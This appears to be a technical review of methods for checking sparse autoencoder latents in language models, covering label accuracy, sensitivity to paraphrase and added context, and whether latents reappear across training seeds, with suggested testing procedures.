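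A low ranking score doesn't prove that a latent is polysemantic, because a latent for one concept could vary in strength for reasons that a label of at most 15 words leaves out. Synthetic data gives more direct evidence, because the concepts are known and no judge is needed. Across 210 SAEs tested on such data, the dominant latents were again less likely to fire for only one concept.

DAME can also miss a second meaning. If Los Angeles always activates the imagined latent more weakly than Socrates does, a judge given the label "Socrates" will correctly rank the Los Angeles passage last. An incomplete label therefore scores well when the missing trigger is the weakest one.

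The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Redundant latents can have quite different labels. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call it feature sharding when several latents write nearly the same thing in different contexts. A label based on when a latent fires describes the context but not what the latents have in common.

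These findings are a reason to check dominant latents especially carefully when trying to explain a large part of an activation. But dominance measures a latent's share of activation inside the SAE, not its effect on the model's output. A rarely active latent could determine a particular answer even if the dominant latents have little influence on it.

### SAEs trained on random models

Even a label that predicts activations well may not describe anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models had their initial weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes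 leaving the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors unchanged. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. Scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, while scores for the control were near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

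A random network can produce latents with clear labels because it still gives each word a fairly consistent activation, from which an SAE can learn a latent for a single word. The label "the word 'serendipitous'" would predict such a latent's activations very well. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower and did not grow in this way.

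The experiment undermines the average score as evidence of learned concepts, but not SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more from trained models than from random ones. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who studied models trained on chess games and found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many concepts in language, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input.

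### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions and another had fixed random encoder rows. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The rest of each SAE trained normally.

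The auto-interpretability test sampled 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini labelled each latent using up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the label to classify 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. In BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one. With random encoder rows, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

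They also compared reconstruction, the accuracy with which a single latent predicts a concept, and success at changing one fact about a subject without changing others. The results for the same BatchTopK SAEs were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Fact editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
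| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study came close to the fully trained SAEs on every measure, so their conclusion that the baselines match those SAEs is too strong. It rests on comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Their significance tests, which cover two models and several layers, favour the fully trained SAEs in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept prediction and 20 of 30 for fact editing. The auto-interpretability scores come from a single run.

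The soft-frozen result is also less surprising given how much training could still change. Auto-interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, and the encoder, which determines this, was still trained. The decoder directions could also move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to the starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent could therefore contain a good deal of a real feature. But raising the limit to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3, reduced concept prediction only from 0.66 to 0.64 and fact editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

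The baselines do show that a high auto-interpretability score is weak evidence about a latent's decoder direction, since a latent with a clear label could write a direction that is mostly random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves, and propose requiring new types of SAE to beat these baselines.

Their experiments on synthetic data also showed that SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well yet recover very different shares of the underlying features. They built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, and almost all of those were common features. BatchTopK did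 far better in Tang and colleagues' test, where the features overlapped much less.

### Words with several meanings

Other evidence suggests that SAEs do separate meanings that are hard to tell apart in the raw activations. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test built from 1,112 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair share a word, such as "space". In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. In the other half, it has different meanings, such as outer space and a gap between teeth.

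When the shared word had different meanings in the two sentences of a pair, the SAE's latent activations at that word were much further apart than GPT-2's own activations. In the "space" example, the strongest latent in the astronaut sentence had an output direction that favoured words like "flight" and "gravity", while the strongest in the teeth sentence favoured "occupied" and "vacated".

Distance alone is weak evidence, because an SAE that activated latents at random would put the two meanings even further apart. PS-Eval's main test controls for this by including pairs with the same meaning. An SAE gets a pair right if its strongest latent is the same when the meaning is the same and different when the meaning differs. The best SAEs tested scored about 67%, compared with the 50% that random latents would score. SAEs also did better than an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty,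 so sparsity seems to help.

Publicly available SAEs did less well. One for GPT-2 scored 66%, but those for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored 51% and 52%, barely above chance. When the meanings differed, the strongest latent was the same in 62% of pairs for GPT-2 and 70% for Gemma. Those latents need not be polysemantic, since some may stand for the word itself. Minegishi and colleagues also warn that the strongest latent may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. Still, the results are a good reason to test a latent labelled "outer space" on sentences about other kinds of space.

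### A checking procedure

The procedure below tests what a single latent fires on, for someone who plans to rely on that latent. It does not test the latent's sensitivity (how reliably it fires on texts that resemble its activating examples) or the effects of editing it.

1. Record the latent's activations on a large corpus that resembles the texts of interest. If it fires only a few times, use more text before deciding on a label.

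2. Sort the activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and read 20 passages from each. Suppose that Los Angeles causes one in 50 of the imagined latent's activations, all of them in the weakest group, where it would then account for one in five. Twenty passages from that group would miss it only 1% of the time. Forty passages spread evenly over all ten groups would include just four from the weakest and miss it 41% of the time. Even 20 passages can miss a rarer trigger: they have a 95% chance of including one only if it causes at least 14% of the activations in its group.

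3. Write a label from these passages and test it on new ones from every group, using both detection and fuzzing. Include non-activating passages that are close to the label, such as passages about Plato for a latent labelled "Socrates". Report the score for each group separately, because an average can hide a failure at low activations. If the label works only above a certain strength, make that threshold part of the label.

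4. Read the activating passages that the judge got wrong. If several have something in common, they may reveal another trigger. Revise the label and test it on fresh passages. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) automates a similar cycle, in which an AI agent proposes a label, tests it against real SAE activations and refines it.

5. Write texts that distinguish the label from plausible alternatives. Kissane and colleagues considered whether their "board" latent might respond to any repeated sequence, or whenever the model expected "board" next. They gave the model repeated random tokens, and the latent fired only where "board" had come next before. They then wrote a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", where the model expected "board". The latent stayed silent until they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

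6. Count how many different tokens activate the latent. If nearly all of its activation falls on one word, label it as a latent for that word unless the tests show that context matters. Then look for other latents with similar decoder directions and compare their labels, since each may describe only one of the contexts in which the SAE writes that direction.

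## Checking whether a latent fires consistently across inputs

A latent can fail to fire on many texts that match its label, even when every text that does activate it matches. If a latent labelled "harmful requests" fires only on harmful requests, but on just half of them, its activating examples will all fit the label and won't reveal the missed half. A tester has to collect texts that contain the concept and check whether the latent fires on them.

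### How small changes switch a latent off

The encoder gives each latent a score, and the activation rule then determines which latents are active. TopK keeps only the $k$ highest scores, so whether one latent is active depends on the scores of the others. Suppose $k = 2$ and three latents have scores of 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0, so the first two are active. If a small change in the text raises the third score to 2.2, the second latent switches off even though its score is still 2.1. Someone looking only at activations would see it fall from 2.1 to zero and might conclude that its concept had disappeared.

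A fixed threshold, as in JumpReLU, removes this competition. With a threshold of 1.5, all three latents are active both before and after the change. But a latent close to its threshold can still switch off. If the threshold were 2.05, a drop of 0.1 in the second latent's own score would switch it off. BatchTopK also uses a fixed threshold after training, so it then behaves like JumpReLU.

An active latent's margin is the distance between its score and the point at which it would switch off. Under TopK, the margin is the latent's score minus the highest score that was not selected. In the example, this is 3.0 for the first latent and 0.1 for the second. Under JumpReLU, the margin is the score minus the threshold. The smaller the margin, the smaller the change in the text that can switch the latent off.

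### Testing on similar texts

A latent's sensitivity is how often it fires on texts that resemble its activating examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated it for thousands of latents. For each latent, they collected 15 activating passages, each with ten tokens on either side of the activating one. They marked the activating tokens, showed the passages to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity was the share of ten new passages that activated it.

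The prompt deliberately left out the latent's label. A label that is too broad would produce texts unrelated to what the latent responds to, and its failure to fire on them would be mistaken for inconsistency. In early trials, adding an automatically written label made the new passages less likely to activate the latent.

The most detailed test used an SAE with about 1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, and those with clear labels usually fired reliably. But of 1,347 latents with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the texts written to match them. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

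Low sensitivity could also mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check this, the researchers had annotators compare passages with a latent's real examples, without telling them where each passage came from. The annotators judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated to the examples.

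One weakness of the generated passages is that about 30% of them had five or fewer tokens before the word that should have activated the latent, and latents failed to fire more often on these passages. Eight of the clearly labelled latents had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the cause may be that passages opened with the trigger word, since a latent that needs preceding text is unlikely to fire there.

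Tian and colleagues also filtered out most latents before testing. A latent had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples had to still activate it after being shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled from the large SAE passed. The 6% figure applies only to latents that fire fairly often and need little context, and the rate among the roughly four fifths that were filtered out is unknown.

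Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million. The filter removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the averages cover differently selected groups. The decline persisted when the researchers changed the filter's cutoff and when they adjusted for how often latents fire. Feature absorption, which is more common in wider SAEs, could cause such a decline, but sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption.

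### Paraphrases and the cutoff

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents that stop firing when a text is reworded are the ones with small margins. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2. GPT-4o paraphrased short texts, and the researchers checked by hand that each paraphrase kept the meaning. They then counted how many of the latents selected on the original text were not selected on the paraphrase.

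Margin predicted the losses well. When the cases were sorted by margin into eight equal groups, 94% of latents in the lowest group dropped out, against 45% in the fifth and 0.6% in the highest. A JumpReLU SAE uses a fixed threshold, so a latent can't drop out because other latents score higher, but it can still drop out if its own score changes. One trained for Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern, with losses falling from 62% nearest the threshold to 1.5% farthest from it.

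The number of active latents mattered more than the width of the SAE. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, and measured how often "rare" latents, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, stayed active on the paraphrase:

| Setting varied | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $k$ (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

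Raising $k$ also improved reconstruction. Someone who chose among these SAEs by reconstruction error would therefore have picked one whose latents were less reliable.

Competition at the cutoff may not be the main cause of the effect of $k$, although Huang and colleagues explain it that way. They note that when $k$ is large, the lowest selected score is often negative, and their SAEs set negative scores to zero. In that case TopK has already selected every latent with a positive score, and a latent can go silent only if its own score falls to zero or below. An SAE trained with a large $k$ may have more weakly active latents, which any rewording can silence. The eight margin groups also contain almost exactly 128 cases per paraphrase, which is the number that TopK selects, so they seem to include latents that were selected but never active. The 94% may therefore overstate the share of active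 latents that were lost.

Other details limit how well the results apply to ordinary use. The researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text and then encoded the average, although the SAEs were trained on single tokens. A latent that fires strongly on one word could fire weakly on the average. The "rare" latents were also not especially rare. For the largest SAE, the results exclude latents that fired on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, which made up about 74% of the latents that fired at all.

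The study also describes the loss of reliability as specific to rare latents, but its figures show a similar loss among more common ones. Between the SAE with 3,072 latents and $k = 32$ and the one with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, the rate fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents and from 0.683 to 0.617 for latents that fired on 5% to 50% of tokens. Only the two dozen most common latents kept rates close to 1.

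These results partly conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active latents and lower sensitivity in wider ones. The two studies used different texts, different ranges of width and mostly different activation rules, so each result may hold for the SAEs it came from. When Huang and colleagues kept $k$ at 64 on Gemma 2 9B and made the SAE four times as wide, the rate fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding about width. Neither study supports a general rule for choosing $k$ or width, so researchers have to measure sensitivity on the particular SAE they are using.

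### Training latents to survive paraphrase

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda \,\operatorname{mean}_i\, \max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $i$ runs over the latents active on the original text, and $a_i(x')$ is latent $i$'s score on the paraphrase $x'$. $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the highest scores below the cutoff on the paraphrase (eight of them in the chosen version), with more weight on the higher ones. The required lead over $B(x')$, $\gamma$, was 0.01, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term. If a latent scores 2.1 on the paraphrase and $B(x')$ is 2.3, it contributes $0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21$ to the average. If it beats $B(x')$ by 0.01 or more, it contributes nothing.

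With this term, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose from 0.585 to 0.707 on the texts used to choose the settings, and from 0.467 to 0.555 on 1,712 new pairs. Reconstruction error hardly changed. A simpler remedy, training for a wider gap at the cutoff on every text, quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered the share to 0.428. Training the whole active set to match between the original and the paraphrase raised the share to 0.655.

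The repair worked less well on other models. The share rose by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 figures are also less reliable than they appear, because the study elsewhere reports 0.454 for the same unrepaired SAE, apparently under the same procedure. The difference between the two unrepaired values is larger than the gain from the repair.

The repaired latents may not track meaning any better. In a further test, the share of latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share active on a paraphrase of a different text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507. The difference between the two grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so most of the gain came from latents firing more widely. Even before the repair, nearly half of the latents active on one text were also active on a paraphrase of an unrelated one, so a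 high retention rate means little without this comparison.

### Adding an adjective

A paraphrase replaces words, so a latent tied to particular words can be expected to switch off. Bolik and colleagues made a smaller change, adding an adjective but keeping the noun. They compared the noun's signatures, the sets of latents active on a token or phrase, in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They expected the noun to keep its latents and gain some for the colour.

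Their measure, the lost-latent rate, is the share of the original signature that disappears:

$$R = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

$S_0$ is the noun's signature without adjectives, $S_k$ is its signature after $k$ adjectives, and $S_0 \setminus S_k$ contains the latents in the first set but not the second. In an invented example, "shovel" activates latents for tools, gardens, metal, long handles and nouns that follow "a". In "yellow shovel", the same word activates latents for tools, gardens, metal, yellow things and nouns that follow an adjective. Two of the original five latents are gone, so $R = 2/5$, or 40%. The new latents don't affect $R$.

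The rates of 20% to 60% reported earlier come from 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives each. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss. Losses also grew with depth and, for a single adjective, levelled off at around 50% in later layers.

The design of TopK SAEs prevents them from passing this test, but most of the SAEs that Bolik and colleagues tested have no fixed number of active latents, so competition between latents can't explain the general result. The losses also aren't inevitable, because when the researchers trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features, combining two features mostly preserved the latents for each if the SAE was wide enough.

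To check whether the lost latents had been active at earlier layers, Bolik and colleagues applied the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing to those layers. In Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was about 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and 80% in Mistral 7B. The researchers infer that the model often keeps using the information in these latents, and that an SAE misses it because it is applied at only one point in the computation. The evidence is indirect, because an SAE trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another, and a latent's activity at an earlier layer doesn't show that the model used it.

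In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents, which had been active earlier, had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. Their directions had apparently faded from the activation, with nothing opposing them. But "near zero" meant any score between a latent's threshold and the negative of that threshold, so it included latents that had only just missed firing. In Mistral, nearly all the lost latents had strongly negative scores.

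Interference between overlapping directions could also silence latents. To test this, the researchers added up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions to the noun's activation. In some layers, this silenced as many latents as real adjectives did. In the Gemma models, however, it silenced latents mainly in early and middle layers, whereas adjectives silenced more in later ones. The combined added vector was as long as the activation itself, so the experiment shows that interference can silence many latents but doesn't establish that a single adjective causes that much interference.

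Absorption could also explain the lost latents, since a latent for yellow tools might replace one for tools. Bolik and colleagues argue that it isn't the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates to other types. This comparison is weak because all the Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma 3 models and all the other types were for other models, so a difference between models could hide a difference between SAE types.

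That leaves much of the loss unexplained, including its growth with depth and the many lost latents that were not active at any earlier layer. Some of the loss may not be a fault, because the lost-latent rate counts every latent active on the noun, including any that represent grammar or position. In the invented example, the latent for nouns that follow "a" should have switched off, but the one for long handles should have stayed on. The large effect of the first adjective fits this explanation, because that adjective separates the noun from "a". The researchers found the lost latents slightly harder to label than the others, but did not sort them by meaning.

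### Which rewrites change the most

Adding text elsewhere in a prompt can change a signature even more than adding an adjective. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) applied six kinds of rewrite to 1,000 short prompts and measured the effect in 27 SAEs across eight language models. They compared versions of a prompt at the last token of a phrase that all of them contained. One prompt was "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

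| Rewrite | Change to the example | Overlap | Switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant context | Adds "The office window was closed before lunch." in front | 0.38 | 47% |
| Distracting context | Adds an instruction to ignore a note about bicycles | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction wrapper | Adds "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format wrapper | Adds "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 48% |
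| Punctuation | Adds a comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% |
| Word substitution | Replaces "Maya" with "Olivia" | 0.78 | 13% |

Overlap is the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The last column gives the share of latents active in the original that are inactive in the rewrite.

A larger change in meaning doesn't always switch off more latents. Replacing Maya with Olivia changes who bought the tickets, yet it switched off far fewer latents than the wrappers, which don't change the facts. Attention to the added text seems to be one major cause. In Pythia-70M, where added sentences had an especially strong effect, blocking the model's attention to them reduced the change in the most affected latents to 5–10% of its original size.

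Many of these changes are also repeatable. Mei and Ma selected latents that changed strongly and in a consistent direction across several versions of a rewrite. On new versions, these latents changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random latents from the same strongly affected pool. If a format wrapper silences a latent in a few tests, it will probably do so again in use, so a short test with the intended format is worthwhile.

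The latents that change most when a prompt is rewritten are not always the ones a classifier relies on most. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then rewrote the prompts without changing the classifiers. Between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions changed, depending on the model and the rewrite. In Llama 3.1 8B, punctuation edits changed the most affected latents less than half as much as irrelevant context did. Yet the punctuation edits clearly reduced the classifier's average margin for correct answers, while irrelevant context had no clear effect on it.

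Some latents remain reliable across varied inputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found latents in Gemma 2 that, across several datasets, were good indicators of whether a question can be answered. The standard method of searching for latents failed to find them.

### When switching off is a fault

Whether a latent should keep firing when a text is rewritten depends on what the latent represents. Some labels describe only surface form, such as a prefix or a pattern of capital letters, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for many of the latents that retraining failed to reproduce. A latent for capitalised words should stop firing when a paraphrase puts the word in lower case. If that latent is labelled "names of companies", the label is wrong, but the latent is firing consistently. A latent for the opening words of a text should likewise stop firing on those words when someone adds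 a sentence in front of them.

If the labelled concept is still in the text and the latent is silent, there are several possible reasons:

- Another latent may have taken over, as in absorption or feature splitting. The SAE then still represents the concept, but a reader who watches only one latent will miss it.
- The activation may contain the concept while no latent reports it, because the score fell just below the cutoff or the information is in the SAE's error term.
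- The language model may not represent the concept at that token and layer. It may have done so earlier, or it may represent it on a different word. No SAE trained on that activation could then recover it.

When a latent doesn't fire on a text that contains the concept, a linear probe for the concept can help show whether the problem lies in the SAE or the model. If the probe still detects the concept, the problem is probably in the SAE. If it doesn't, the model may have dropped the information or moved it. The probe needs the same tests on rewritten texts, since it may have learned something that only correlates with the concept.

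The reason a latent fails to fire matters less to someone who uses that latent alone to detect a concept, because every failure is a missed detection. Inconsistent firing also limits editing by ablation, which does nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive, even if the model is using the concept there. It doesn't directly block steering, which doesn't depend on the latent's activation.

### A procedure for testing consistency

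This procedure assumes that the latent already has a label that fits its activating texts.

1. Write down which changes the latent should survive. A latent for sarcasm should survive a change of topic, and one for the word "sarcastic" should not survive a synonym. Do this before looking at any results, so that failures can't quietly become exceptions.

2. Collect activating passages from the whole range of activation strengths, and check that the latent still fires on them after shortening. If it doesn't, use longer passages. Discarding the latent at this point would hide its dependence on context.

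3. Have a language model write new passages from these examples, without the label, and ask for at least a sentence before the part that should activate the latent. Ten passages are enough to compare averages over many latents, but too few to judge one. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 will fire on six or fewer of ten passages 12% of the time, and almost never on 60 or fewer of a hundred. Read the passages that fail, and remove any that don't contain the concept.

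4. Rewrite the texts that do activate the latent. Include paraphrases, added sentences, punctuation changes and the exact formats in which the latent will be used, such as a chat template or a system prompt. Compare the same word before and after where possible. Otherwise, state in advance how many active tokens count as firing, because latents can also flicker between adjacent tokens (a problem that Temporal SAEs are trained to reduce). Report each kind of rewrite separately.

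5. Run the latent on unrelated texts and on near misses, such as sincere praise for a latent labelled "sarcasm". Report these rates beside the sensitivity. A latent that fires on 70% of matching texts and 45% of unrelated ones is a poor detector, and one that fires on 70% and 1% may be a good one.

6. For each failure, look at the latent's score before the activation rule. If the score held steady and the latent lost its place under TopK, reading the score directly may solve the problem, though it will also let in more interference. If the score fell, compare the latent's margin on the original texts in cases where it survived and cases where it didn't. There may be a strength above which it is reliable, which can then become part of the label.

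7. List the latents that became active where the tested one went silent. If the same few keep appearing, test them together as a group, counting the concept as present when any of them fires, and repeat step 5 for the group because its false alarms will add up. If no replacement appears, train a probe on the same activations, and if that fails too, try other tokens and earlier layers.

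## Checking whether a latent reappears when the autoencoder is retrained

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed, and SAEs that differ only in their seed can learn different latents. The tests described so far can't detect this, because a latent can have a clear label and fire reliably in one SAE even if no other SAE contains it. To find out whether a latent reappears, a researcher has to train more SAEs with different seeds and look for it in each.

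### Matching latents between SAEs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers match latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A common rule counts two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. This is far above chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of only about 0.14 to the nearest of 16,384 other random directions. But a threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so two matched latents can add noticeably different vectors to the SAE's reconstruction.

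Latents from two SAEs can be matched many-to-one or one-to-one. In many-to-one matching, each latent is paired with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if another latent has the same neighbour. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. If one SAE has two near-copies of a latent for "the" and the other has only one, many-to-one matching pairs both copies with it, while one-to-one matching pairs one of them with an unrelated latent. The choice has made little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got almost the same share of matched latents either way, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods selected nearly identical sets.

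Requiring the encoder to match too makes a bigger difference. Paulo and Belrose pair latents once by encoder row and once by decoder direction, and call a latent shared only if both pairings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) compares this rule with a looser, decoder-only one on the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but fewer than 2% met Paulo and Belrose's standard.

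The threshold is partly a matter of judgment. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, fewer latents in every type of SAE counted as stable, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, chose their thresholds by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checking whether reconstruction improved, which would mean that the smaller SAE had lacked that information. The threshold was a similarity of about 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so the same cutoff may not mean the same thing in two models.

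SAEs can also match because they started with the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the team's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with archetypal SAEs, which tie latents to examples in the training data. Runs of these SAEs share a fixed starting point, so they agree perfectly before training begins.

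### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs from different seeds on the same data in the same order. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. The figure was 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

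Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 GPT-2 SAEs to estimate a separate probability for each latent. These were TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on layer 7. For latent $i$ in one of these SAEs, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j\, \cos\bigl(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\}$$

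Here $d_j^{(s)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ in SAE $s$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By this definition, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

The 30% and the 52% measure different things. A latent has to reappear in nearly every run to count towards the 52%, whereas the 30% describes a single pair of runs. The closest equivalent to the 30% is the average of 0.75, though it comes from a looser rule, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The SAEs were also trained on different parts of different language models, and the Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents.

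Size alone could account for much of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in SAEs with more latents, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that matches between seeds fell from 92% at 512 latents to 55% at 32,768, although the larger SAE also had twice as many active latents. But size doesn't have the same effect in every model. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share at layer 7 fell from 8% to 5% in GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M. The unstable share also varied with depth, from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10, so a rate published for one SAE is a poor guide to the rate for another.

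### What the unstable latents contribute

In GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. From the label alone, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable in 88 of 100 cases.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each group matters by setting latents to zero and checking how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. At the average rates, this more than compensates for the difference, since four unstable latents together fire on 0.72% of tokens. Even so, removing the unstable latents hardly changed the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones made it much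 worse. GPT-2's next-word predictions showed the same pattern when the researchers replaced its activations with these reconstructions.

These are averages over ordinary text, and a latent that contributes little on average may be decisive on the few texts where it fires. Some unmatched latents also have clear, specific meanings. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activations with 87% accuracy, yet its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

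### Different latents, similar subspaces

A latent can fail to reappear because the new SAE doesn't represent that part of activation space or because it divides that part differently. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues compared unstable and stable latents as groups, measuring each group's effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions its decoder directions spread over. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones, out of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

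They then found the dimensions that best described the unstable latents of one SAE, and these dimensions described the unstable latents of another SAE almost as well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on a new SAE. The unstable latents of different SAEs therefore seem to lie in much the same region but point in different directions within it. The region is not small, though, so some of the agreement would arise by chance. A subspace of 500 dimensions out of 768 would contain about 65% of a random vector's squared length.

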